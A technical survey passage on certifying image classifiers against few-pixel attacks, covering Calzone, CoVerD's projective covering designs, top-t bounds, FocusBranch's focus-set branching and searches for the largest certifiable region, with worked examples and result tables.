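Calzone decides how large its blocks should be separately for each network and image. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, which presents its successor CoVerD, describes the procedure:

1. Calzone picks 400 random regions of every size up to 99 pixels and runs GPUPoly on them. This gives an estimated success rate and average time for each size.
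2. From these estimates it chooses a decreasing series of block sizes that ends at t.
3. It takes a covering of the whole image with blocks of the first size and runs GPUPoly on each block.
4. If GPUPoly fails on a block, Calzone covers the pixels of that block with smaller blocks of the next size in the series and checks those.
5. If GPUPoly fails on a block of exactly t pixels, a MILP solver decides the case exactly. A counterexample ends the search, and otherwise Calzone moves on to the next block.

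The image is certified once no blocks remain. Since its final fallback is exact, Calzone is complete as well as sound, given enough time. Sampling errors can make it choose a slow series of sizes, but they cannot invalidate a proof. The sampling takes almost 40,000 checks at 17 milliseconds each, or about 11 minutes on one GPU.

Refinement saves much work when only a few sets of pixels cause a block to fail. Suppose a block of 32 pixels, which contains 35,960 sets of four, fails at t = 4. Gordon and Stinson's tables list a covering of 32 points with 30 blocks of 16, and another of 16 points with 30 blocks of eight. If a single set of four pixels causes the failure and lies in just one block at each stage, Calzone checks 30 blocks of 16 pixels, 30 blocks of eight and 70 sets of four, then calls the MILP solver once. These 130 extra checks take about two seconds.

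#### The cost formula

To choose the series, Calzone minimises its expected running time, as Deng and colleagues note in their summary of the method. Write $\tau_k$ for the average time of a check on k pixels, $p_k$ for the share of such checks that succeed, and $N(v,k,t)$ for the number of blocks in the available covering. If the first blocks have k pixels, the expected total is

$$N(v,k,t)\,\big(\tau_k+(1-p_k)\,R_k\big)$$

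where $R_k$ is the expected time needed to settle a failed block of k pixels. A small k makes $N$ large, while a large k lowers $p_k$ and raises the cost of repairing failures. In outline, $R_k$ depends on the best next size k′:

$$R_k=\min_{t\le k'<k}\ N(k,k',t)\,\big(\tau_{k'}+f_{k'|k}\,R_{k'}\big)$$

Here $f_{k'|k}$ is the share of k′-pixel blocks that fail inside a failed k-pixel block, and $R_t$ is the average time a MILP call takes. Dynamic programming starts at $R_t$ and works upwards, so each value is available before it is used. With sizes up to 99, there are fewer than 5,000 pairs of sizes to compare.

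The share f is larger than the failure rate of random regions because if a 34-pixel region fails, any 41-pixel region that contains it will almost certainly fail too. The failure rates measured earlier were 5.95% for 34-pixel blocks and 34.15% for 41-pixel blocks, so about 17% (5.95 divided by 34.15) of the 34-pixel blocks inside a failed 41-pixel block should fail, nearly three times the usual rate.

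Refinement works badly when the same few pixels keep causing failures. If GPUPoly failed on every region containing a certain pair of pixels, even regions of only four pixels, then at t = 4 all 305,371 sets of four that include the pair would go to the MILP solver. At one second each, these would take 85 hours to solve, even if every other region passed at the first attempt.

### Why ready-made coverings were too large

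Calzone takes its coverings from a database built in advance. For small numbers of points, good coverings were available online in the La Jolla Combinatorics Repository, which collected them from 1996 until it closed to further changes on March 1, 2026. Hundreds of researchers contributed tens of thousands of improvements. The archived dataset, *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026), contains the best known coverings for fewer than 100 points, blocks of up to 25 points, and t up to 8.

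Collections of this kind are useful for refining failed blocks, which never exceed 99 pixels in Calzone. The first covering is harder because it has to span all 784 pixels of an MNIST image or all 1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image. It also matters most, since every later refinement starts from one of its blocks.

Searching directly for a good covering is infeasible at this size. The greedy algorithm that Gordon and colleagues describe repeatedly adds the block that contains the most uncovered t-sets. It keeps a counter for every possible block, and 784 pixels have more than 10⁵⁹ possible blocks of size 34.

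Other general constructions assemble a large covering from smaller ones. One in Gordon and colleagues' paper divides the points into two groups and deals separately with each way a t-set can be split between them. With 14 points in two groups of seven, blocks of six and t = 2, three blocks cover the pairs inside the first group and another three cover those inside the second. For mixed pairs, the construction can cover the first group with four blocks of two and the second with two blocks of four, then join them in all eight combinations, which brings the total to 14 blocks. Doubling every point of the Fano plane covers all the pairs with only seven. Uneven groups need fewer than 14 blocks in this example, but still more than seven.

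The waste becomes serious for whole images. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* reports that Calzone's coverings were four times the Schönheim bound at t = 4 and 8.4 times the bound at t = 5. At t = 5, Calzone often failed to finish within its limit of five hours per image.

### Coverings from linear equations

CoVerD starts from coverings based on projective geometry, which Gordon and colleagues describe as very good and often optimal. The Fano plane is the smallest of them. They come from systems of linear equations in which all arithmetic is modulo a prime q. (Powers of primes also work, with a slightly different arithmetic.)

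For t = 4, give each point a label of five numbers between 0 and 22, not all zero, and compute modulo q = 23. Two labels count as the same if one is a multiple of the other. Each block consists of the points whose labels $(u_0,\dots,u_4)$ satisfy one equation

$$a_0u_0+a_1u_1+a_2u_2+a_3u_3+a_4u_4\equiv 0 \pmod{23}$$

with its own coefficients a, which are again not all zero. Any four points lie together in some block. To find it, we need coefficients that satisfy the equation for all four labels. That means solving four equations in five unknowns with zero on the right-hand side, and such a system always has a solution other than zero.

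There are 292,561 different labels and, up to multiples, the same number of equations. Each equation holds for 12,720 labels, or about one in 23. In the general version of this construction, there are

$$v'=\frac{q^{t+1}-1}{q-1}$$

points and as many blocks, each with $k'=(q^t-1)/(q-1)$ points. Projective geometry also supplies coverings defined by several equations at once, which have more blocks than points.

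Projective geometry gives coverings only for certain combinations of point count and block size, and none suits an MNIST image directly. For 364 points and t = 5, for example, the only available block size is 121. Each check would then have to let a third of the image's pixels vary, and GPUPoly would be unlikely to prove robustness for regions that large.

#### Keeping only the image's pixels

CoVerD therefore chooses a covering with more points than the image has pixels. It assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes all other points from the blocks. Every set of t pixels still lies in some block, because the original covering had a block containing all t of them and the deletion removed only points without pixels.

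Gordon and colleagues had already used this idea, but they then made all blocks the same size by padding those that were too small and dividing those that were too large into several new ones. CoVerD skips both steps and calls the result a covering verification design. Verification doesn't require blocks of equal size. Smaller blocks are easier to prove, and a larger block might pass as it is, so dividing it in advance could create unnecessary work. CoVerD's planner has already computed how best to refine the blocks that fail.

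The Fano plane shows what happens to the sizes. If only points 3, 5, 6 and 7 remain, the blocks become

$$\{\},\ \{3,5\},\ \{3,6\},\ \{5,7\},\ \{5,6\},\ \{6,7\},\ \{3,7\}$$

If points 1 to 4 remain instead, they become

$$\{1,2,4\},\ \{2,3\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{4\},\ \{1\},\ \{2\},\ \{1,3\}$$

The two lists look quite different, yet the average block size is 12/7 in both and the variance is 24/49 in both. CoVerD's developers proved that this always happens. In a projective covering, every point lies in the same number of blocks and so does every pair of points. The number of points that remain therefore fixes the sum of the block sizes and the sum of their squares, whichever points they are. For v pixels, the mean and variance are

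$$\mu=v\,\frac{k'}{v'},\qquad \sigma^2=\mu\left(1-\frac{k'}{v'}\right)\frac{v'-v}{v'-1}$$

The last two factors are below 1, so the variance is always smaller than the mean. For the covering with q = 23 on an MNIST image, blocks average 34.1 pixels with a standard deviation of 5.7, and about 13% have 41 pixels or more.

#### Fewer blocks than the bound allows

These mixed coverings have on average 8% fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound at t = 4 and 15% fewer at t = 5. This is possible because the bound applies only to coverings with blocks of equal size. For an MNIST image at t = 4, such a covering needs at least 347,981 blocks of 34 pixels or 305,917 blocks of 35, while CoVerD's covering has 292,561 blocks.

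The advantage comes from the larger blocks. A block of 28 pixels contains 20,475 sets of four, and a block of 40 contains 91,390. Their average is 55,933, well above the 46,376 sets in a block of 34. The larger blocks also fail more often, so using 8% fewer blocks doesn't necessarily save 8% of the time. Most of the improvement over Calzone comes from avoiding coverings several times the size of the bound.

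### Choosing a covering before building it

Since the mean and variance don't depend on which points remain, CoVerD can estimate how many blocks of each size a covering will contain without constructing it. It combines this estimate with GPUPoly's measured success rates and times, adds the expected cost of refining failed blocks, and selects the covering with the lowest predicted total. The formula is Calzone's, except that the first blocks now have a range of sizes:

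$$N\sum_j \pi_j\,\big(\tau_j+(1-p_j)R_j\big)$$

where N is the number of blocks and $\pi_j$ is the estimated share with j pixels.

An MNIST example at t = 4 compares the options for q = 19 and q = 23, which are consecutive because 20, 21 and 22 are neither primes nor powers of primes. The success rates are those measured for regions of 41 and 34 pixels, and the number of failures is calculated as if every block had the average size.

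| | q = 19 | q = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 137,561 | 292,561 |
| Average pixels per block | 41 | 34 |
| Success rate at that size | 65.85% | 94.05% |
| First checks, on one GPU at 17 ms each | 39 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Failed blocks | 47,000 | 17,400 |
| Predicted total time | 27.92 minutes | 21.20 minutes |

CoVerD divides the blocks among several GPUs, so the predicted total times are shorter than one GPU would need for the first checks alone. The covering with q = 23 needs more than twice as many first checks, but its predicted total time is 24% lower because it leaves about 30,000 fewer blocks to refine.

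The original projective covering would take up a lot of memory if CoVerD stored it. With q = 23, it has 292,561 blocks of 12,720 points each, or 3.7 billion entries. Deleting the points that don't stand for pixels leaves only about ten million. For larger t, the original can be too large to fit in memory.

A block depends only on its own equations and the labels of the 784 pixels, so a program can generate blocks one at a time. While constructing the original covering, CoVerD deletes the unneeded points and divides the resulting blocks among the GPUs. It doesn't need a prepared database of first coverings, so it can handle images of a new size immediately.

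### Results from three to six pixels

On average, CoVerD proved images robust 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at t = 5. Its first coverings are about a quarter and a tenth the size of Calzone's, respectively. The speedups are smaller than these reductions, probably because both tools still have to refine failed blocks and call the MILP solver. CoVerD also certified some images within 42 minutes at t = 6, which had not been attempted with Calzone.

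Its limit was five hours per image. On a harder set of tests, CoVerD completed only 73% of the analyses, even with the smaller coverings.

The number of GPUPoly checks, a measure of the work, grows with t. The next table gives the average for robust images on ConvSmallPGD, a small convolutional MNIST network trained on adversarial examples.

| t | Sets of t pixels | Average GPUPoly checks | Sets per check |
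|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 9,937 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 171,848 | 91,000 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1,730,609 | 1.4 million |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5,856,433 | 54 million |

From t = 3 to t = 6, the number of sets grows almost four-million-fold, but the number of checks grows 589-fold. At 17 milliseconds each, the checks would take under three minutes on one GPU at t = 3 and 28 hours at t = 6. Finishing the t = 6 checks within five hours requires a machine with several GPUs.

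The average number of checks increases 17-fold from t = 3 to t = 4, tenfold from t = 4 to t = 5, and only 3.4-fold from t = 5 to t = 6. These averages cover different images, and the ones that remain at t = 6 are easier, so the smaller increases don't show that growth slows down. An image that is robust against three changed pixels may not be robust against six, and even if it is, the proof may not finish in time.

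A projective covering with about $q^t$ blocks has an average of roughly 784/q pixels per block. If all the checks belonged to the first covering, the averages in the table would correspond to blocks of about 36 pixels at t = 3 and 58 pixels at t = 6. Some checks come from refinement, so the first blocks were probably larger still. GPUPoly must therefore have been able to prove much larger regions around the images solved at t = 6. At t = 6, blocks of 36 pixels would require about 99 million checks per image, which would take 19 days on one GPU.

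Deng and colleagues later ran CoVerD with a time limit of 30 minutes instead of five hours. At t = 5 they had 740 cases with no known attack, across 11 networks. CoVerD certified 99 of the 319 cases on convolutional networks, but only one of the 421 on fully connected networks. Five of the six fully connected networks had been trained against few-pixel attacks, but this evidently did not make regions with dozens of free pixels provable in the time allowed. With the same time limit, a later version of CoVerD that accounts for the t-pixel limit inside each block certified 375 of the 740 cases.

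## Tighter bounds and branching for t-pixel attacks

When CoVerD checks a 34-pixel region for an attacker who may change t = 4 pixels, GPUPoly bounds the margin over a box in which all 34 pixels can change at once, so the proof must also cover attacks that the threat model forbids. If every pixel had the same influence on the margin, the linear bound would subtract that influence 34 times, although the attacker can change only four pixels. Two verifiers from 2026 reduce this overcounting. One counts only t changes in each bound, and the other also divides the t-pixel ball in a new way.

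### Counting only t changed pixels

A linear bound on a neuron or on the margin has the form $c+\sum_i w_i z_i$. Changing pixel i can lower it by at most $|d_i|$, where $d_i\le 0$ is the pixel's contribution from the closed-form minimum given earlier. A box allows every pixel in the region S to change, so its minimum includes all k contributions. If at most t pixels change, all other contributions are zero. The worst attack on this function picks the t pixels with the most negative contributions and pushes each to the end of its range:

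$$\min\Big(c+\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i\in T} d_i$$

where T contains the t pixels of S with the lowest $d_i$. This is the top-t bound. Upper bounds use the t largest possible increases instead. For a colour image, the verifier adds up each pixel's three channel contributions before it compares pixels.

The verifier uses this formula for the hidden neurons as well as for the margin. This narrows the neurons' intervals, so fewer ReLUs are unstable and the lines around those that remain unstable fit more closely. Finding the t lowest contributions takes one pass over the region, so the computation still grows in proportion to k. For a region of exactly t pixels, the formula gives the same result as the box because the attacker may change all of them.

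Chiang and colleagues had used a simpler version in their interval training, which limits only the first layer's intervals and ignores the pixels' current values, so it allows a white pixel to become even brighter. The limit helps less in convolutional networks. A neuron with a 3×3 window takes input from nine pixels, and at t = 10 the attacker may change all of them. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first layer's windows to 11×11 to get tighter bounds, but fully connected networks still had much higher certified accuracy, at 90.8% against 75.9% on MNIST with t = 4, and 25.6% against 13.8% on CIFAR-10 with t = 10.

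*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended CROWN and similar methods to networks of any structure. Its software library, auto_LiRPA, applies the top-t formula once backsubstitution has expressed the bound as a function of the pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen generalised the formula to colour images and to any range of pixel values.

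Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA reported some images as verified even though other tools had found attacks within the limit. The formula is sound, but the library's code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some networks take inputs rescaled to a different range.

### The convex hull of a t-pixel ball

The smallest box around a t-pixel ball is the space of all images, but the ball's convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it) is much smaller. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this hull exactly.

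They measure how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance available in that direction:

$$\delta_i(z)=\begin{cases}(z_i-x_i)/(1-x_i) & \text{if } z_i>x_i\\ (x_i-z_i)/x_i & \text{if } z_i<x_i\\ 0 & \text{if } z_i=x_i\end{cases}$$

For a pixel with the original value 0.2, both 0.6 and 0.1 are at distance ½, since each lies halfway to the end of the range. The theorem states that the hull consists of all images whose distances add up to at most t:

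$$\mathrm{Conv}\big(B_0^t(x)\big)=\Big\{z\in[0,1]^v:\ \sum_i\delta_i(z)\le t\Big\}$$

For an all-black image with t = 1, the hull therefore contains images with two half-grey pixels, which the ball excludes. In colour images, a pixel's distance is the largest of its three channel distances.

Without the limits on pixel values, the condition on the sum defines a polytope that resembles an L1 ball (the set of images whose total change across all pixels is within a fixed limit) but has a different scale in each direction. The hull is the part of this polytope inside the box.

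Every image with at most t changed pixels satisfies the condition, because no distance exceeds 1 inside the box. The set on the right therefore contains the ball and, because it is convex, the ball's hull. For the reverse inclusion, it is enough to check the corners of the set on the right, since a closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its corners.

Suppose a corner had a pixel partway between its original value and an end of its range. If the distances add up to less than t, we can move this pixel slightly in either direction and stay inside the set. The point is then the midpoint of two other points in the set, so it is not a corner. If the distances add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also be partway, because t is a whole number. We can increase one distance and reduce the other by the same amount, or do the reverse, so the point is again a midpoint. Every corner therefore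 has at most t changed pixels, each at an end of its range, and so belongs to the t-pixel ball.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The top-t bound gives the function's exact minimum over the ball, so no tighter convex enclosure of the permitted images could improve it. Any remaining looseness comes from the lines used to bound the ReLUs.

#### Why almost equal volumes give very different bounds

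For a region of k pixels, the polytope has $t^k/k!$ times the volume of the box. With 34 pixels and t = 4, the box has about 10¹⁸ times the volume of the hull, while the polytope is only 0.2% larger than the hull. Judging by volume alone, a verifier might seem able to use the polytope and ignore the box.

But a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, and the polytope has corners far outside the box. At these corners, a single pixel uses the whole allowance and moves t times as far as its range permits. With t = 4, a black pixel would reach a brightness of 4. The regions near these corners contain almost none of the volume, but they determine the bound, which subtracts t times the largest single contribution instead of the sum of the t largest contributions.

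Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three bounds on three networks with one image each, using 500 random regions of each size up to 200 pixels. The top-t bound always proved at least as many regions as the box, and it helped most when t was small or the region was large. For t above 4, the polytope alone did worse than the box.

### A three-input network that only the top-t bound certifies

The small network from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen that served as an example earlier shows all three bounds at work. Its inputs range over [−1, 1], the original is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the attacker may change two inputs. The two hidden neurons and the output are

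$$n_1=2y_1-3y_2+7y_3,\quad n_2=-4y_1+2y_2+3y_3,\quad o=8+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2)$$

and the claim to prove is that o never falls below zero.

The second neuron's upper bound matters because a high value lowers the output. The neuron starts at 3.15. Moving $y_1$ to −1 adds 2.8, moving $y_2$ to 1 adds 2, and moving $y_3$ to 1 adds 1.05. The box allows all three changes, so its upper bound is 9. The polytope counts the largest change twice, which gives 8.75. The top-t bound adds only the two largest changes, which gives 7.95.

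To bound the output from below, the verifier replaces the first ReLU with its lower line, which is zero here, and the second with its upper line. The upper line meets the ReLU at the upper end of the interval, so the output is at least 8 minus the upper limit of $n_2$.

| | Box | Polytope alone | Two-pixel ball (top-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | [−12, 12] | [−19.15, 9.95] | [−10.6, 9.55] |
| $n_2$ | [−9, 9] | [−7.25, 8.75] | [−7, 7.95] |
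| Output | [−1, 32] | [−0.75, 34.6] | [0.05, 31.15] |

Only the last column proves the claim. Its lower limit is exact in this case, because the input (−1, 1, 0.65) changes two values and produces an output of 0.05.

### Why the bound still needs regions

With the top-t bound, a verifier can check the whole t-pixel ball at once, without dividing the image into regions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried this at t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network, the single check certified 94 of the 97 images that Calzone had found robust. On three smaller convolutional MNIST networks, it certified 36 of 95, 57 of 93 and 43 of 94. It certified none of the 313 robust images for the other four networks: a large convolutional MNIST network, two Fashion-MNIST (grayscale clothing images) networks and one CIFAR-10 network.

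An invented network shows what goes wrong. It has 100 pixels in [−1, 1], all 0 in the original, and one hidden neuron for each pixel. The margin is

$$10-\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

If the attacker may change one pixel, the margin cannot fall below 9. But any pixel could be the one that changes, so the verifier has to treat all 100 neurons as unstable. The upper line for each neuron is ½(x + 1), which equals ½ even when the pixel stays at 0. The 100 lines subtract 50 and the one permitted change subtracts another ½, so the bound is −40.5.

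Inside a region of k pixels, only k neurons are unstable and the top-t bound is 10 − k/2 − ½. This bound is positive for up to 18 pixels, so six regions are enough to certify the image. With a plain box, the bound would be 10 − k, which allows nine pixels per region and requires 12 regions. Tighter relaxations could not raise the box's limit above nine pixels, because a box with ten free pixels contains an image whose margin is zero.

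### CoVerD with top-t bounds

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore built the top-t bound into GPUPoly and used it in CoVerD to check each region. The coverings and the refinement of failed regions work as before, but each check is now limited to images with at most t changed pixels in the region. More regions pass, so CoVerD can use fewer, larger regions, of up to 200 pixels. The running time of a single check hardly changes.

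They tested the same eight networks with ten images each. For each network, they used the largest t from CoVerD's earlier experiments, a value between 3 and 6. Both versions ran on eight GPUs with a limit of five hours per image. They used three random seeds to reduce the effect of a lucky choice of covering.

On robust images, the new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The largest gain was on a small convolutional MNIST network at t = 5, and the smallest was on the large convolutional MNIST network at t = 3. These ratios somewhat understate the improvement because they leave out the seven images on which the original CoVerD ran out of time with every seed. With the new bound, CoVerD certified six of them, taking between one and three and a half hours.

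The gain was also small on the CIFAR-10 network, at about 1.5 times. Deng and colleagues note that verifying this network and the large MNIST network depends heavily on the MILP solver even at t = 3. This probably explains the small gains, because the solver handles sets of exactly t pixels, and the top-t bound is no tighter than the box for those sets.

### Branching on the pixels an attack includes

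CoVerD can verify a set of t pixels only through a region that contains all of them. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also verify sets together that share only some of their pixels. For example, it may prove that no successful five-pixel attack includes both pixel 10 and pixel 11, wherever the other three pixels are. On an MNIST image, that proof covers 79.4 million sets of five pixels, while a region of 34 pixels contains only 278,256.

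A *focus set* S and a *level* l define each subproblem, or node. The node contains all images with at most t changed pixels, of which at most t − l lie outside S. If the attacker uses all t changes, at least l of them must be in S. At level 0, S imposes no restriction, so the node is the whole t-pixel ball. At level t, no change may lie outside S, so the node is the kind of region that CoVerD checks with top-t bounds.

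Deng and colleagues illustrate this with an image of eight pixels, t = 4, and the node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the node because only pixels 5 and 6 lie outside the focus set, but an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not, because three of those pixels lie outside. The node contains 53 of the 70 possible sets of four pixels.

#### Bounding a node

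FocusBranch extends the top-t formula to account for the focus set. It takes the l largest contributions from the focus set, then the t − l largest from all remaining pixels, including those left in the focus set.

To add numbers to the example, suppose the pixels can lower the margin by the following amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 5 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

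Over the whole ball, the worst four pixels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, which together subtract 30. But all four lie outside the focus set, and the node allows only two such pixels. The node's bound therefore uses pixels 1 and 7 from the focus set and pixels 2 and 4 from outside it, which together subtract 26.

#### Two ways to divide a node

If the bound doesn't prove a node safe, FocusBranch divides the node. When the focus set has more pixels than the level requires, FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets, using a covering design for sets of l pixels. In the example, it can replace {1, 3, 7, 8} with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} and keep the level at 2, because every pair of the original four pixels occurs in at least one of these sets.

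When the number of pixels in the focus set equals the level, all of them are already assumed to change. FocusBranch then adds one more pixel to the set and raises the level by one. For example, the node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, one for each of the other pixels.

Suppose the margin on the original image is 25.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the reductions stay the same throughout. (In practice FocusBranch recomputes the ReLU lines for every node, which usually tightens the bounds.) The search then goes as follows:

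| Focus set | Level | Total reduction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 7, 8} | 2 | 26 | Cover with three sets |
| {1, 3, 8} | 2 | 24 | Safe |
| {3, 7, 8} | 2 | 23 | Safe |
| {1, 3, 7} | 2 | 26 | Cover with three pairs |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 24 | Safe |
| {3, 7} | 2 | 23 | Safe |
| {1, 7} | 2 | 26 | Add one pixel |

Adding pixel 3, 5, 6 or 8 to {1, 7} gives a safe node. Adding pixel 2 or 4 does not, and in both cases the only combination that remains unproved is {1, 2, 4, 7}. It has four pixels at level 4, so FocusBranch cannot divide it further and passes it to the MILP solver. It is the only one of the node's 53 sets that needs an exact check.

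Different nodes can lead to the same larger set, and FocusBranch uses this to save work. If it has proved that no successful attack includes both pixels 1 and 5, it can drop {1, 3, 5} without checking it, even if it hasn't ruled out the pairs {1, 3} and {3, 5}. A three-pixel node needs its own check only if none of its three pairs has been ruled out.

### Choosing the starting level

An MNIST image has 784 one-pixel nodes at level 1 and 306,936 two-pixel nodes at level 2. The nodes at either level cover the entire ball, for any t. Starting at a low level therefore needs few checks, but each node still allows many changes anywhere in the image, so its bound may be too loose. Starting at level t gives tighter bounds but many more nodes.

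FocusBranch chooses a level for each image. It samples nodes at every level, usually up to 800 for each size of focus set, and measures how many it can prove and how long the checks take. It then uses Calzone's dynamic programming to plan the coverings and estimates the total time for each level, including the extra time from adding pixels to nodes that fail. The search starts at the level with the lowest estimate.

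Random samples can miss rare failures, which might make very large focus sets look safer than they are. To guard against this, FocusBranch first follows the nodes with the worst bounds from one level to the next. If it still finds unproved nodes at a level from 3 to 6, it limits the focus sets in the first covering at that level to an average of 15 pixels. A bad estimate can slow verification but cannot make a proof invalid.

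FocusBranch's starting level depends heavily on the network architecture. At t = 5, it started below level 5 for 290 of the 367 images it verified on fully connected networks, but for only one of the 274 on convolutional networks.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the small windows of convolutional layers. A bound on an early neuron depends on only a few pixels, so allowing one or two changes anywhere in the image can widen the bound by much of the amount that changing all of those pixels would. The invented network with 100 neurons is an extreme case, since each neuron depends on a single pixel. At level t, pixels outside the focus set cannot change, so neurons that depend only on those pixels keep their exact values.

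### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected and seven convolutional networks on a machine with four GPUs, limiting each image to 1,800 seconds (3,600 for the largest network). They used 100 images per network, except for the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network, which they tested on ten images each and only at t = 3.

The FocusBranch experiments excluded misclassified images and images with a known attack of at most t pixels before verification. The known attacks came from σ-zero for grayscale images and from earlier work for CIFAR-10. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the remaining images at t = 3, 98.8% at t = 4 and 86.6% at t = 5. At t = 6 the rate ranged from 8.5% on a Fashion-MNIST network to 88.7% on a small convolutional MNIST network.

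Because of the filtering, these percentages are higher than the share of all images that received a certificate. The counts at t = 5 show the difference:

| Images at t = 5 | Fully connected | Convolutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 598 | 460 | 1,058 |
| No known attack | 421 | 319 | 740 |
| Verified by FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |
| Verified by CoVerD with top-t bounds | 179 | 196 | 375 |
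| Verified by the original CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |

By this calculation, FocusBranch certified 61% of the correctly classified images at t = 5 and 35% at t = 6. Some of the unverified candidates may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has found.

At t = 3, FocusBranch and CoVerD with top-t bounds both verified every candidate on the 11 networks with 100 images each, but FocusBranch was faster. On the fully connected network with 512 neurons, it took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 26.6 for CoVerD with top-t bounds.

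#### What each branching rule contributes

Deng and colleagues compared the two branching rules on a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, on which FocusBranch uses both low and high starting levels. There were 70 candidates at t = 5.

| Version | Verified |
|---|---|
| Full FocusBranch | 61 |
| Only covering focus sets, starting at level 5 | 56 |
| Only adding pixels, starting at level 0 | 49 |
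| CoVerD with top-t bounds | 31 |

Using both rules verified more images than using either alone, but only five more than covering alone. The version that only covers focus sets divides the ball in essentially the same way as CoVerD with top-t bounds, yet it verified 25 more images. Most of the improvement on this network therefore comes from the implementation, which checks many nodes together in batches on the GPU. Batching is also the main source of the gains on convolutional networks.

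The new branching probably matters more on the four other fully connected networks that Deng and colleagues trained against few-pixel attacks. At t = 5, FocusBranch started below level 5 for all 259 images it verified on these networks.

This training also makes verification easier. The network in the ablation is a retrained version of another tested network, which was originally trained against L-infinity attacks. Retraining raised the share of candidates verified from 69.1% to 87.1% at t = 5, and from 22.0% to 48.3% at t = 6.

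Little has been tested beyond small grayscale classifiers, and the results for the two hardest networks cover only a few images. On the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates at t = 3, and CoVerD with top-t bounds verified seven. On CIFAR-10, filtering left five of the ten images, and FocusBranch verified four of them.

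## Finding the largest region that can be certified

A verifier for t-pixel attacks has to cover every set of pixels an attacker might pick. An analyst can instead choose the region and ask how large it can become before the proof fails. The maximum size depends on which pixels the region includes, how far each may change, and which verifier the analyst uses.

### One boundary along a fixed order

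If a region is robust, so is every part of it. Suppose every pixel of T also belongs to S. An image that differs from the original only at pixels in T then differs from it only at pixels in S, so $I_T(x)\subseteq I_S(x)$. A minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so for every rival label j

$$\min_{z\in I_T(x)}\big(f_y(z)-f_j(z)\big)\ \ge\ \min_{z\in I_S(x)}\big(f_y(z)-f_j(z)\big)$$

If the right side is positive, the left side is too.

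Let $S_k$ be the first k of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, taken in a fixed order. Each region contains the one before it, so there is a single boundary k\* such that the network is robust on $S_k$ for every k up to k\* and for no larger k.

Suppose k\* is 34. Adding one pixel at a time takes 35 checks, and it would take 784 if the whole image were robust. Binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time, takes ten checks: 392, 196, 98, 49, 24, 36, 30, 33, 34 and 35 pixels.

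Exponential search doubles the size until a check fails, then repeatedly halves the last interval. It needs 12 checks here. If k\* is 3, it needs four, while binary search needs nine. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it for a related problem, finding where the verdict changes in a sequence of neuron splits.

The longest robust $S_k$ is not necessarily the largest robust region, because one influential pixel early in the order can end the search. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1, and five pixels, A to E, can lower it by 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The search stops after A and B, because adding C would bring the total reduction to 1.1. If the search skips C, it can add D and E, giving a region of four pixels with a total reduction of 0.9. Starting with C leads to the region {C, A, E}, which has only three pixels but cannot be extended.

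### Why "unknown" misleads the search

Monotonicity holds for the network's real behaviour but not for a verifier's results. Suppose the verifier certifies the region of 24 pixels but times out on 36. A binary search that treats the timeout as a failure never tests more than 36 pixels, although the true boundary may be at 60. The region it returns is certified, but its size is only a lower bound on k\*. The verifier may even certify a larger region after timing out on a smaller one, because the solver happens to split on better neurons.

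A safer search records both the largest region it has proved robust and the smallest one in which it has found a counterexample. If these have 24 and 80 pixels, the boundary lies between 24 and 79 pixels, inclusive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are similarly careful in *ProCerDCL*, which searches over noise levels using statistical tests instead of proofs. They report only the largest level they tested and certified.

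Checks near the boundary tend to be the hardest. A loose bound is enough to certify a region well below the boundary, because the lowest margin is far above zero, but a proof just below it needs an almost exact bound. An attack soon finds a counterexample well above the boundary, where many images fool the network, but may miss the counterexamples just above it if they occupy a tiny part of the region. Six of the ten checks in the binary search above fall within ten pixels of the boundary, so the saving in time can be much smaller than the saving in checks.

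### Verified explanations

Most work on large analyst-chosen regions comes from research on explaining a network's decisions. A verified explanation is a set of pixels that, if kept at their values, guarantee the network's answer even when the other pixels change within a given limit. To make the explanation small, a program frees as many pixels to change as it can. The freed pixels form a certified region, and the rest are the explanation.

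VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) starts with an empty region and tries to add each pixel once. It adds a pixel if the verifier proves that the classifier's answer stays the same when that pixel and all the pixels already in the region vary together. Otherwise the pixel stays fixed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) still describes this one-by-one search as the standard method for general networks.

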